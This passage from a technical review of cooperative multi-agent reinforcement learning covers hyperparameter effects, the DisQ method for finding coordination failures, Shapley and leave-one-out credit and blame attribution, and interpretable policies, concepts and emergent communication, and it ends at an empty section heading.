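In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter had a larger effect than switching between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Li and colleagues recommend several hyperparameter settings, some of which contradict common practice. They also checked which of these recommendations still helped when they combined the best settings for a task.

| Setting | What it does | Advice | Still helpful in combination |
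|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the best saved version of the team instead of the last | Use it | Yes |
| Critic's learning rate | Sets how fast the value network changes | Higher than the policy's | Yes |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets during training | Leave it out | Yes |
| Parameter sharing | Gives all agents one network | Only for agents with similar roles | Yes, for similar agents |
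| Leaky ReLU | Lets a unit in the network pass on a weak signal where a standard one would pass on none | Use it | No |
| GAE | Averages several estimates of how much better an action was than expected | Leave it out | No |

Whether to give each agent its own network depends heavily on the task. Doing so cut the average reward from 18.6 to 11.6 on one small StarCraft map, but raised the reward from 19,273 to 28,280 in a simulated running robot whose joints are separate agents.

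With the best settings for each task, cooperation rose by 52.6 per cent, robustness by 34.8 per cent and resilience by 60.3 per cent. Li and colleagues then applied these settings to ERNIE, which trains smooth policies, and the corresponding gains were 89.4, 65.8 and 83.0 per cent. Gains this large complicate comparisons between robust methods. If researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, some of its lead may come from the tuning.

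The gains may be overstated because Li and colleagues selected the winners on the same measures they reported. Early stopping keeps the saved version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, so its choice cannot score lower on that sum than the final version. They chose the best settings for each task in the same way. Even if 34 versions were equally good, the best would look about two standard errors better than the average by chance. Choosing the settings with some seeds and perturbations and measuring the gain with others would give a fairer estimate. The results with ERNIE are a partial check, since they required new training but used the same tasks.

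A separate problem with the measure of environmental robustness is that some of the changes Li and colleagues list alter only the scoring, such as changes to the penalty for a collision between quadrotors or the reward for rotating an object. Two swarms that fly the same course could therefore get different scores. Another change, to how often training reuses past experience, should have no effect on a team that has finished training.

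All three algorithms adjust their policies directly, which suits tasks with continuous movements. The study therefore provides no evidence about QMIX or other value factorisation methods. Li and colleagues call their environments "real-world" because they are modelled on existing robots or use real traffic and grid data, but all the tests took place in simulation.

### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its effort on episodes that go well. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) propose DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), a method for choosing which episodes to run. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation, so a large disagreement between their estimates may mean they are about to work against each other.

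Suppose one robot expects a return of 100 from its best action and another expects only 20. The difference of 80 is their Q-value gap. For larger teams, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes in it, and $Q_i$ is that agent's estimate of the return. If three robots estimate returns of 100, 90 and 20, the pairwise differences are 10, 80 and 70, so $D(s)$ is 160.

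The tester first runs 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that about nine in ten of their starting states fall below. Another program then proposes new starting states, and DisQ runs only those above the threshold. Checking a state takes one calculation per agent and no simulation, so the rejected cases take almost no computing time.

The most striking result comes from Speaker Listener, a task in which a speaker that cannot move has to guide a listener to the correct landmark. Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5 per cent under random testing. They combined DisQ with random proposals and also with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the starting positions that produced the worst returns. The table shows results for agents with separate networks.

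| Search method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Using genetic search and DisQ together, Gross and colleagues found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, whereas random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The genetic search alone doubled the failure rate, and adding DisQ doubled it again. However, the genetic search without DisQ found the most failures in total, so DisQ is most useful when each episode takes a lot of time or computation.

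The definition of failure is relative, which limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Even in episodes not counted as failures, the listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark 64 per cent of the time. A low return also does not show that poor coordination was the cause, as one agent may have acted badly. In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks without colliding, agents with separate networks collided in 48 per cent of failures and 22 per cent of other episodes.

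### Where disagreement is a poor guide

DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, a game in which a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. No search method changed the average return by more than 0.3 per cent. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4 per cent of the variation in returns, so a test that examines only the start gives little information about the return. DisQ also did not help in a coin-collecting game when the agents had separate networks. When three agents with a shared network had to cover landmarks, DisQ with random proposals found failures in 3.4 per cent of episodes, fewer than random testing did. The genetic search found failures in 20.7 per cent of episodes on its own, but in only 5.9 per cent with DisQ.

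Many failures develop only after the start. In the two-agent landmark task with separate networks, 22 per cent of failures had a large gap at the start, 60 per cent developed one only later, and 18 per cent never had one. In the zombie game, between 63 and 85 per cent of failures never had one, depending on the type of training.

Watching for gaps throughout the episode would cause many false alarms. In the landmark task with separate networks, a gap appeared at some point in 82 per cent of failures and in 38 per cent of other episodes. Because failures are rare, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. With a shared network, gaps were about as common in successful episodes as in failures.

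Agents' estimates can differ without the agents being in conflict. A robot that can hear a survivor has good reason to expect more reward than a robot behind a concrete wall, and both may be right given what they have observed. The gap between estimates is also useful only if the estimates are accurate. On partly trained teams with a shared network, DisQ with random proposals sometimes found fewer failures than random testing did.

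The method needs a separate estimate of the return for each agent. MAPPO's critic does not estimate the return for each action, and MADDPG would need a different definition of the gap. QMIX is also a poor fit because its per-agent values do not estimate the return.

### Conditions that nobody tested

If a rescue team completes about 3,000 simulated missions without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand missions, provided they are like the simulated ones. Suppose the simulator never includes aftershocks, 2 per cent of real missions have them, and the team fails every time they occur. The real failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, 20 times that limit. Running another 3,000 missions in the same simulator would lower the limit without revealing the problem.

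Testers can add aftershocks once somebody thinks of them, but there are too many combinations of perturbations to test them all. Li and colleagues' 13 types alone form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Results for single perturbations do not show what happens when several occur together. Chen and colleagues applied several changes at once, such as altered physics and delayed actions, to the strongest policies from their tests. The combination did more harm than any single change, and every policy fell below half its normal score.

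It is also unsafe to leave out a test condition because it looks minor. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a two-armed robot used camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the images cut its performance to a third. Changing their brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

A DisQ search that finds no failures is also only weak evidence of safety, because DisQ skips every failure that starts without a large gap. A mathematical guarantee can cover conditions nobody has simulated, but only if they belong to the set its designers defined. If an aftershock shakes the building and neither the tests nor the guarantee covered aftershocks, the operator has no measured failure rate for that situation.

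## Working out which agent caused the result

A test can expose a failure without identifying the agent that caused it, because a shared reward does not show which agents earned it. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) gives an example from Harvest, a game in which six trained agents gather apples. One agent wandered around the map without picking any. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450.

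Researchers divide a shared result among agents for two purposes. One is credit assignment during training, when each agent needs a signal about which of its actions helped. An example is the difference reward, $D_i=G-G_{-i}$, where $G$ is the team's score and $G_{-i}$ is the score without agent $i$. Agent $i$'s action has no effect on $G_{-i}$, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's score. The signal can be an inaccurate measure of how much an agent contributed and still change its policy in the right direction.

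People use explanations after training, when they want to know which robot to repair or withdraw. The size of each agent's contribution matters at that point, and a high return does not show that the estimated sizes are correct. Training and explanation often use the same mathematics. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025), for example, trains agents with the Shapley value, which other researchers use to explain trained teams.

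### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose robots A, B and C clear rubble and earn a point per block. A and B each clear 2 blocks when working alone. C only carries a lamp, so it clears none alone, and it adds nothing when it joins just A or just B. A and B together clear 6, and all three clear 10.

The leave-one-out difference is what the team loses without one agent:

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

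where $N$ is the full team and $v$ is what a group earns. Without A, the other two earn 2, so A's difference is 8. B's is also 8, and C's is 4. These add up to 20, twice what the team earned.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what an agent adds to every possible group of teammates $S$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

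The weights come from supposing that the $n$ agents arrive one at a time, crediting each with what its arrival adds, and averaging that credit over all orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

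The Shapley values add up to 10, and they treat joint work differently from the leave-one-out method. Of the 10 points, A and B earn 2 each alone, 2 more come from A and B working together, and the last 4 require all three robots. Leave-one-out credits each robot with all of those last 4 points, while the Shapley value gives each a third of them. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that shares out exactly the total, treats equal contributors equally, bases an agent's share only on what it adds to each group, and never lowers that share when those additions rise.

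The right number depends on the decision. An operator who wants to know how many points the team would lose by withdrawing C needs the leave-one-out value, 4, because 1.33 is far too low. But leave-one-out is misleading when agents can replace each other. If two robots carry radios and either radio is enough to earn 10 points, each robot has a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of 5. An operator who took the 0 to mean "useless" might withdraw both robots and lose the 10 points.

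### What the estimates cost

Exact Shapley values require the return of every possible group. Four robots form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 robots form more than a million. Estimating each group's return also takes many episodes, because luck affects the result.

Heuillet and colleagues therefore draw a random group $M$ times for each agent, and for each draw they run one episode with the agent and one without it. With $M$ at 1,000 and five agents, that makes 10,000 episodes, which took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor. The draws have to follow Shapley's weights. If every group were equally likely, the rubble example would give 4, 4 and 1, which is a different measure called the Banzhaf index, and the values would add up to one point less than the team's total.

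In one test, three predators with speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 chased prey with a speed of 1.3. The estimates ranked the predators in the same order as their catches. They differed from the exact values by 8 per cent on average for the two faster predators and by 53 per cent for the slowest, whose value was close to zero. Heuillet and colleagues stress that the values are averages over many episodes and cannot explain a single episode or action.

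Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, use a cheaper score based on leave-one-out:

$$\text{Importance}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^{t}-r^{t}_{-i}\big)$$

One method scores each agent's contribution by comparing the team's actual reward, $r^t$, with the reward when agent $i$ does nothing, $r^t_{-i}$. It does this at each of $T$ steps, using one copy of the simulator per agent, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. By contrast, computing exact Shapley values for 20 agents took about two hours for a single step. In level-based foraging and a simulated warehouse, the method's scores correlated strongly with Shapley values and with each agent's individual reward, which the simulator recorded but the agents did not receive.

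Mahjoub and colleagues used the score to study why MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, beat it at foraging. MAA2C's agents contributed more equally, which suits a game that assigns strengths at random in every episode. Teams without parameter sharing did worse, and in some of them a few agents made most of the contribution. But each comparison came from a single training run, and unequal contributions may result from poor training rather than cause it.

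The score also misses delayed contributions because it compares rewards only within the same step. A robot that props up a ceiling gets no credit when a teammate finds a survivor underneath it a minute later. Similarly, the best known strategy on the StarCraft map MMM2 requires some marines to die early, and those marines score low because they earn nothing afterwards.

### Importance at a given moment

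*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes such delayed effects into account. It defines an agent's importance at a given step as the change in the episode's total reward if the agent's action becomes random. Trying every combination of agents and steps would take too long, so the paper's method, EMAI, trains a second set of agents to do the search. Each of these "masking" agents observes one member of the original team and decides at every step whether to replace its action with a random one. Masking agents earn a bonus for every replacement but are penalised if the team's total reward moves away from its usual level, so they learn to leave important actions unchanged. EMAI doesn't need access to the original team's networks, but it must be trained again for every team.

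To test EMAI, Chen, Wang and colleagues randomised the action of the agent it ranked highest at each step, then compared the change in reward with the change from randomising the action of an agent picked by chance. EMAI outperformed the alternatives in all seven tasks, by 11 to 118 per cent. With 27 agents, the alternatives did about as well as picking by chance, or worse.

This test favours EMAI because it was also trained by randomising actions. In a more convincing test, the researchers added noise to the observations of the top-ranked agent on the StarCraft map 8m. The team's reward fell by 1.43 with EMAI's choice of agent and by 0.41 to 0.53 with the other methods' choices. In a survey of 36 people who watched marked replays, 75 per cent said EMAI's choices matched their intuition better, but this is weaker evidence because an intuitive explanation may not be faithful.

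### What takes the missing agent's place

All these methods need the result the team would get without some of its agents, but most simulators cannot remove an agent in the middle of an episode, so something has to act in its place. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen teammate. *MACIE* (2025) has the absent agents follow a baseline policy instead.

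The choice of substitute can completely change an agent's measured contribution. Suppose two robots have learned to always lift the beam together. The payoffs are the same as before: 10 if both lift, −5 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The table shows one robot's leave-one-out contribution under four substitutes.

| What replaces the robot | Team earns on average | Robot's contribution |
|---|---|---|
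| A robot that stands still | −5 | 15 |
| A robot that lifts at random, half the time | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| An older policy that lifts four times in five | 7 | 3 |
| Nothing, and the partner has learned not to lift alone | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the robot's contribution is larger than the team's total score. Its partner has never worked with a robot that stands still, so when the robot does, the partner lifts anyway and the beam slips. Part of the 15 points therefore measures how badly the partner performs beside a motionless robot, rather than how useful the robot is.

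The same problem affects larger teams. On the StarCraft map where ordinary QMIX teams never won with one unit missing, leave-one-out would credit that unit with all their wins, although teams trained with IBAL usually won without it.

In Harvest, the Shapley values with motionless substitutes differed from those with copied actions by 73.1 reward units on average, a large gap when the whole team earned about 450. Heuillet and colleagues prefer motionless substitutes, because agents that move at random hit walls and destroy apple trees. Random agents may also pick some apples by accident, which would lower the trained agents' values, since Shapley values divide only the reward the team earns beyond what a team of substitutes would earn. But Mahjoub and colleagues point out that a motionless agent can still block its teammates, and that some simulators have no action for staying still.

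An attribution therefore always depends on what is substituted for the agent. An operator who wants to know what would happen if robot 3 switched itself off should substitute a motionless robot, and one who is thinking of replacing it should substitute the replacement's policy.

### Why per-agent values are not contributions

The values that value factorisation assigns to each agent are an unreliable measure of contribution because the split between agents is arbitrary, even in the simplest form, where $Q_{tot}=Q_1+Q_2$. Adding 5 to all of robot 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of robot 2's changes neither the total nor either robot's choices, so both versions fit the training data equally well. But an operator comparing the robots would see robot 1's values rise by 10 relative to robot 2's.

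Differences between one robot's values are more meaningful. If the team's value is the sum of the robots' values, the gap between robot 1's values for lifting and searching is what the team stands to gain when robot 1 alone switches. In QMIX, the gap doesn't equal the team's gain, because a mixing network combines the robots' values instead of adding them.

Experiments support this. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared EMAI with alternatives that included per-agent values from QMIX-style methods, and EMAI was more faithful in every task. They also tried to improve the teams by replacing the top-ranked agent's action with one that had worked well in a similar situation. In a football counter-attack, this raised the reward by 1.44 when they used EMAI to choose the agent and lowered it by 0.63 when they used the per-agent values. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Escaping Local Views* that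 researchers still present value factorisation as a source of explanations, and warn that Shapley-style estimates made after training are approximate, can take a lot of computation and may be wrong.

### What would have happened in this episode

After an accident, an operator needs to know whether one robot's decision caused that particular failure. Lawyers use the but-for test, which means checking whether the failure would have happened anyway if the robot had acted differently. To apply this test, researchers represent the episode as a structural causal model, in which fixed rules and random noise determine every state and action. They infer the noise from what happened, change one action, and run the rules again with the inferred noise.

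The data alone often cannot show which agent caused the result. Suppose a beam slips half the time with either of two grips, and this time it slipped with the left one. The right grip would also have failed if a hidden crack caused the slip, but it would have held if each grip fails on different beams. Both explanations predict the same slip rates, so trials with one grip at a time cannot distinguish them, however many are run. Every method of this kind must therefore assume something about how the noise works.

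It is also harder to identify the cause when agents react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. A leading definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, allows some actions to stay fixed while others change. With the poison fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The paper's own definition takes account of what each agent knew when it acted, and does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause. In a card game, correcting for such problems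 changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method.

An action's effect can also pass through other agents. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed case, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given an 82 per cent chance of success. About 45 of those 82 points came through the patient's condition, and 37 through how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards. The researchers used the Shapley value to divide the 37 points between the AI and the clinician, because separate estimates did not add up to the total and were off by as much as 95 per cent. An earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), found that an action's effect often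 depends heavily on how other agents behave.

### Responsibility and blame

An agent can cause a failure without deserving blame for it. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern distinguish cause from blame in *Responsibility and blame*, and define an agent's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before its own action would decide the outcome. In a vote won 6–5, every winning voter has a responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains that in a vote won 11–0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's choice decided the outcome.

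Blame also depends on what the agent knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he should have expected before firing. When robot 3's cracked camera shows a hole that isn't there, its false report may be fully responsible for the detour, but the robot's blame is low if nothing it had observed suggested that the camera was faulty. In the sepsis case, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame rather than all of it if nobody could expect them to predict the AI's responses.

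Blame can also be assigned for a team's overall performance. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides the gap between the best possible return and the actual return among the agents. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a beam, 2 if both search and nothing if only one lifts. If both search, the gap is 8. Neither robot could have improved the result alone, so a method that looks at one agent at a time assigns no blame, whereas the Shapley value assigns 4 to each robot.

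However, under the Shapley value, an agent's blame can rise when it improves the team's result. If robot 1 lifts while robot 2 searches, the team earns 0 and robot 1's blame is 1, because robot 2 could have brought the total to 10 by lifting too. If robot 1 switches to searching, the team earns 2 and robot 1's blame rises to 4. Designers who retrained robots to minimise their blame could therefore make the team perform worse.

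Uncertainty about the agents' policies also creates a risk of blaming an agent for something it did not do. The 2021 paper proposes that an agent should never receive more blame than it would if its policy were fully known. Following this rule leaves some of the gap unexplained. In the experiments, the methods that assigned the most total blame were usually also the least reliable when the policies were uncertain.

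## Policies and messages built to be readable

An operator may learn from an attribution that robot 3 lowered the team's score by ten points, but not which rule robot 3 was following. Some researchers therefore build policies and messages that people can read without a separate explanation.

### Why a joint policy is hard to read

Memory is one reason policies are hard to interpret. Many agents use a recurrent network, which compresses everything the agent has observed into a list of, say, 64 numbers and updates the list at every step. Nobody chose what each number stands for. Two robots with the same camera image of a stairwell may act differently because one heard tapping three minutes ago.

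The decision is also spread over several networks, none of which contains the team's plan. Robot 4 waits beside a beam because a partner usually arrived during training. The wait makes sense only to someone who knows what robot 3 will do, which depends on another network with its own private memory.

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* that methods for scoring how much each input influenced an action typically cover only single decisions. They studied simulated robots that spread out to fill a target shape, such as a star. To find out where the robots were heading, they placed a virtual robot, invisible to the others, at every point on the map and recorded the value the trained critic gave each position. The empty centre had the highest value at first, and the peak moved towards the boundary as the centre filled up, a pattern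 that appears only across many positions and moments.

### Decision trees that copy a trained team

A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. A robot's tree might test whether the nearest sound is to the left and whether the way there is clear, and select "move left" if both are true. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests needed to reach an action, so a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 endings.

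Trees are hard to train directly by trial and error, so a common approach is to train neural networks first and then fit trees that copy them. VIPER, a method for single agents, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the situations it gets into, which include the results of its own mistakes.
2. Label each situation with the action that the neural network would choose.
3. Draw training examples from these records, favouring situations where a bad action is costly.
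4. Fit a new tree to the examples.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The weight of a situation $x$ in step 3 is

$$w(x)=V(x)-\min_{a}Q(x,a),$$

the gap between the network's expected return and the return after the worst action. At the beam, where lifting together earns 10 and lifting alone loses 5, the weight is 15. In an empty corridor where every action is about equally good, it is close to 0.

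Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this to teams in *MAVIPER*. Their simpler version, IVIPER, fits each agent's tree separately while the other agents still use their neural networks. Each tree is therefore fitted without accounting for the other trees, which make more mistakes than the networks. MAVIPER runs all the trees together and grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before it adds a test to one tree, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do and discards examples where too few of them would act correctly. For example, if robot 4's small tree cannot recognise the beam, robot 3 gains nothing from learning to lift in that situation.

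Teams kept at least 75 per cent of their performance when one agent switched from its network to a MAVIPER tree of depth 6. In a harder test, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, replaced every agent's network with a tree of depth 4. They also introduced a faster method, HYDRAVIPER. HYDRAVIPER weights each situation by the gap between the team's best and worst joint actions, then fits the trees separately to the same examples.

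| Task | Measure | Neural networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three targets | Penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Two agents guard two targets | Reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Three traffic signals, Cologne | Queue (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Seven traffic signals, Ingolstadt | Queue (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

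How much performance a team loses therefore depends on the task. In the first task, the best trees had an 18 per cent higher penalty than the networks, and shallower trees did worse. In simulated Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees clearly outperformed the networks they had copied. This may be because HYDRAVIPER tests trees from 100 rounds and keeps the best, whereas the networks came from a single training process. MAVIPER's joint fitting helped in the first two tasks but gave the longest queues in both cities. It also took almost six hours on the first task, compared with under four minutes for HYDRAVIPER.

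These trees are readable partly because they have no memory. Each one selects an action from the current observation alone, so a robot using one could not count taps on a wall unless its designers provided the count as an input.

### Concepts between observation and action

A concept bottleneck keeps the neural network but splits its work into two stages. The network first estimates a set of concepts, such as "survivor nearby" or "way blocked", and then chooses an action from those estimates alone. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a human expert supplies the concepts and can correct a wrong estimate while the agents are running. The corrections partly made up for differences between the simulator and the real world.

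In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun and colleagues remove the need for an expert by letting training find the concepts. Their method, ELV, works as follows:

1. A recurrent network updates the agent's memory of 64 numbers.
2. From this memory, ELV computes 16 concepts. Each has a probability of being present and a vector of 16 numbers, which blends a "present" version and an "absent" version according to that probability.
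3. Another network condenses the concepts of all the agents into a shared context of 32 numbers. During training, this context must contain enough information to reconstruct the full state.
4. Each concept $k$ of agent $i$ receives a weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ for its relevance to the context and a weight $\beta_{i,k}$ for how it interacts with teammates' concepts.
5. The weighted concepts determine the value of each action:

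$$Q_i=w\sum_{k}(\alpha_{i,k}+\beta_{i,k})\,c_{i,k}+b$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is the concept's vector, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. A mixing network such as QMIX's then combines the agents' values during training.

Sun and colleagues compared ELV with nine other methods, including QMIX, VDN and QPLEX. ELV matched the best of them on easy StarCraft maps, where most methods won nearly every game, and clearly outperformed all nine on the hardest maps. It won more than 90 per cent of games on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one extra unit. With VDN's simple sum as its mixer, ELV had high win rates on two maps where ordinary VDN won almost no games. On SMACv2, ELV's lead was largest with ten units a side.

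Readability does not explain all of this lead. ELV also rewards agents during training for reaching situations where their concepts change unexpectedly, and without this bonus the team did badly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Its agents also have more information than QMIX agents, which act on their own histories. In ELV's published equations, the shared context is computed from every agent's concepts during execution as well as training. This may be why ELV did about equally well in a foraging task whether agents could see two squares away or eight. Four rescue robots using ELV would therefore have to exchange their concepts at every step, over unreliable radios.

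A related method, CMQ, puts the concepts in the mixing network instead. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) reports that CMQ beat QMIX and most other methods on hard StarCraft maps. It also describes how an expert could correct a concept after training. But the agents no longer use the mixing network by then, so a correction would change the estimate of the team's value without changing what any agent does.

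### What the concepts mean

Sun and colleagues assigned labels to ELV's concepts only after training. They measured how strongly each concept affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched 11 parts, such as "enemy 1" or "own state", to 11 different concepts. This matching gives every part a concept even if the link is weak, and leaves five of the 16 concepts without a label.

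Some labels seem reasonable. The concept matched to enemy 1 became less active as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died. Sun and colleagues also switched concepts off one at a time in a team that otherwise won all its games. The team won none of ten games without the "enemy 3" concept and one without "enemy 1", but it still won six or seven without the concept for enemy 2, 4 or 5. All five enemies are the same type of unit, so the labels do not explain why the concepts for enemies 1 and 3 matter so much more. Those two concepts may carry information that their labels leave out.

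Researchers call this concept leakage, and ELV's design does little to prevent it. An operator's screen might show a concept as 100 per cent present at two moments, but the 16 numbers behind it can differ, and these numbers determine the action. The 16 concepts contain 256 numbers in total, computed from a memory of 64, so the bottleneck need not filter anything out. Training also encourages the concepts to retain detail, because another network must reconstruct the agent's observation from them. Sun and colleagues mention leakage in their review of earlier work but do not measure it in ELV.

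Fewer concepts would be easier to read, but performance on 3s5z_vs_3s6z dropped sharply with eight. On the most complex maps, 24 concepts worked better than 16.

### Messages that correlate but have no effect

Agents that can communicate often develop their own code. Each agent's network outputs a message, the other agents' networks receive it, and training adjusts all the networks to raise the reward. To translate such a code, researchers usually record which messages occur in which situations. If a robot sends the number 17 before almost every left turn, 17 seems to mean "turning left".

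Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that this can be misleading. They distinguish positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where it changes what the receiver does. Both can be measured by mutual information:

$$I(m;a)=\sum_{m,a}p(m,a)\log\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

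If $a$ is the sender's own next action, the result is called speaker consistency, which measures signalling. It is 0 when the message gives no information about the action.

In the experiment, two agents with partly shared interests saw a new payoff table in every round, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The table below shows speaker consistency for three game sizes.

| Set-up | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
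|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When the program replaced every message with a random one before delivery, the messages that agents tried to send still matched their actions just as well. The match came from the network layers that messages and actions shared, and cannot have developed because it helped the receiver. These layers learn to separate situations by the action they call for, so even an untrained message output reflects the action the agent is about to take.

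Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message while keeping everything else in the game the same, and calculating how the receiver's action probabilities shifted. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. The message had almost no effect 89 per cent of the time in the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the time in the largest. The receiver could predict the sender's action from the payoffs about as well as from the message.

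Simpler tests of listening can give the wrong answer. For example, robot 2 might hear "going left" and follow on some floors but go right on others to cover more ground. Its direction would then seem unrelated to the message when averaged over all floors, even though the message determines it on each floor. Switching the radio off is also an unreliable test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar blank input even if the messages never contained anything useful.

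### Teaching agents human words

Another option is to give the agents a vocabulary that people already know. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents to report what they observed in a few words, mainly compass directions. A rule-based program wrote the correct description of each observation, such as "Prey North", and the agents learned to produce and interpret these descriptions while learning the task. In all five tasks, these agents outperformed agents that invented their own codes, and they used about 1.2 words per message on average.

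The gain came partly from better learning, since agents trained on the descriptions did better than agents that were not, even when neither group could send messages. The shared vocabulary also helped when the researchers combined agents from up to four separate training runs. These mixed teams lost some performance but had the highest success rate of all the methods. Another method, which only pulls the messages agents invent closer to the meaning of human descriptions, lost about as much in mixed teams as a code with no link to language.

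Toquebiau and colleagues also tested how agents respond to messages. They sent the agents messages about prey that did not exist and compared their movements with and without each message. "North" made the agents more likely to go north, but the effect of "West" was less clear because they already tended to go west. The researchers sent the messages themselves and did not test the system with other people. The vocabulary only covers what an agent has observed, so an operator could read that robot 3 had found a survivor to the north, but not why it was heading south.

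Other projects use language models. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model receives a description of the task and writes the rules for messages as Python code, which a programmer can inspect. In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compress free-form sentences into a few numbers that agents can use. The agents also coped with new phrasings. A person can talk to these agents in ordinary English but can't tell from the numbers how they interpreted a sentence.

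*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and Zhou, 2026) makes messages readable through their structure instead of through words. The messages refer to particular groups and objects in the sender's observation. Agents using them did at least as well as agents using other learned codes, while sending up to 23 times less data.

In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026), grounding robots' plans in language raised the share of correctly chosen subgoals from about 60 to nearly 90 per cent. With grounding, the robots changed their strategy after 70 to 72 per cent of human updates, compared with about 50 per cent without it, but more than a quarter of updates still didn't change what the robots did.

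### Whether readable parts make a readable team

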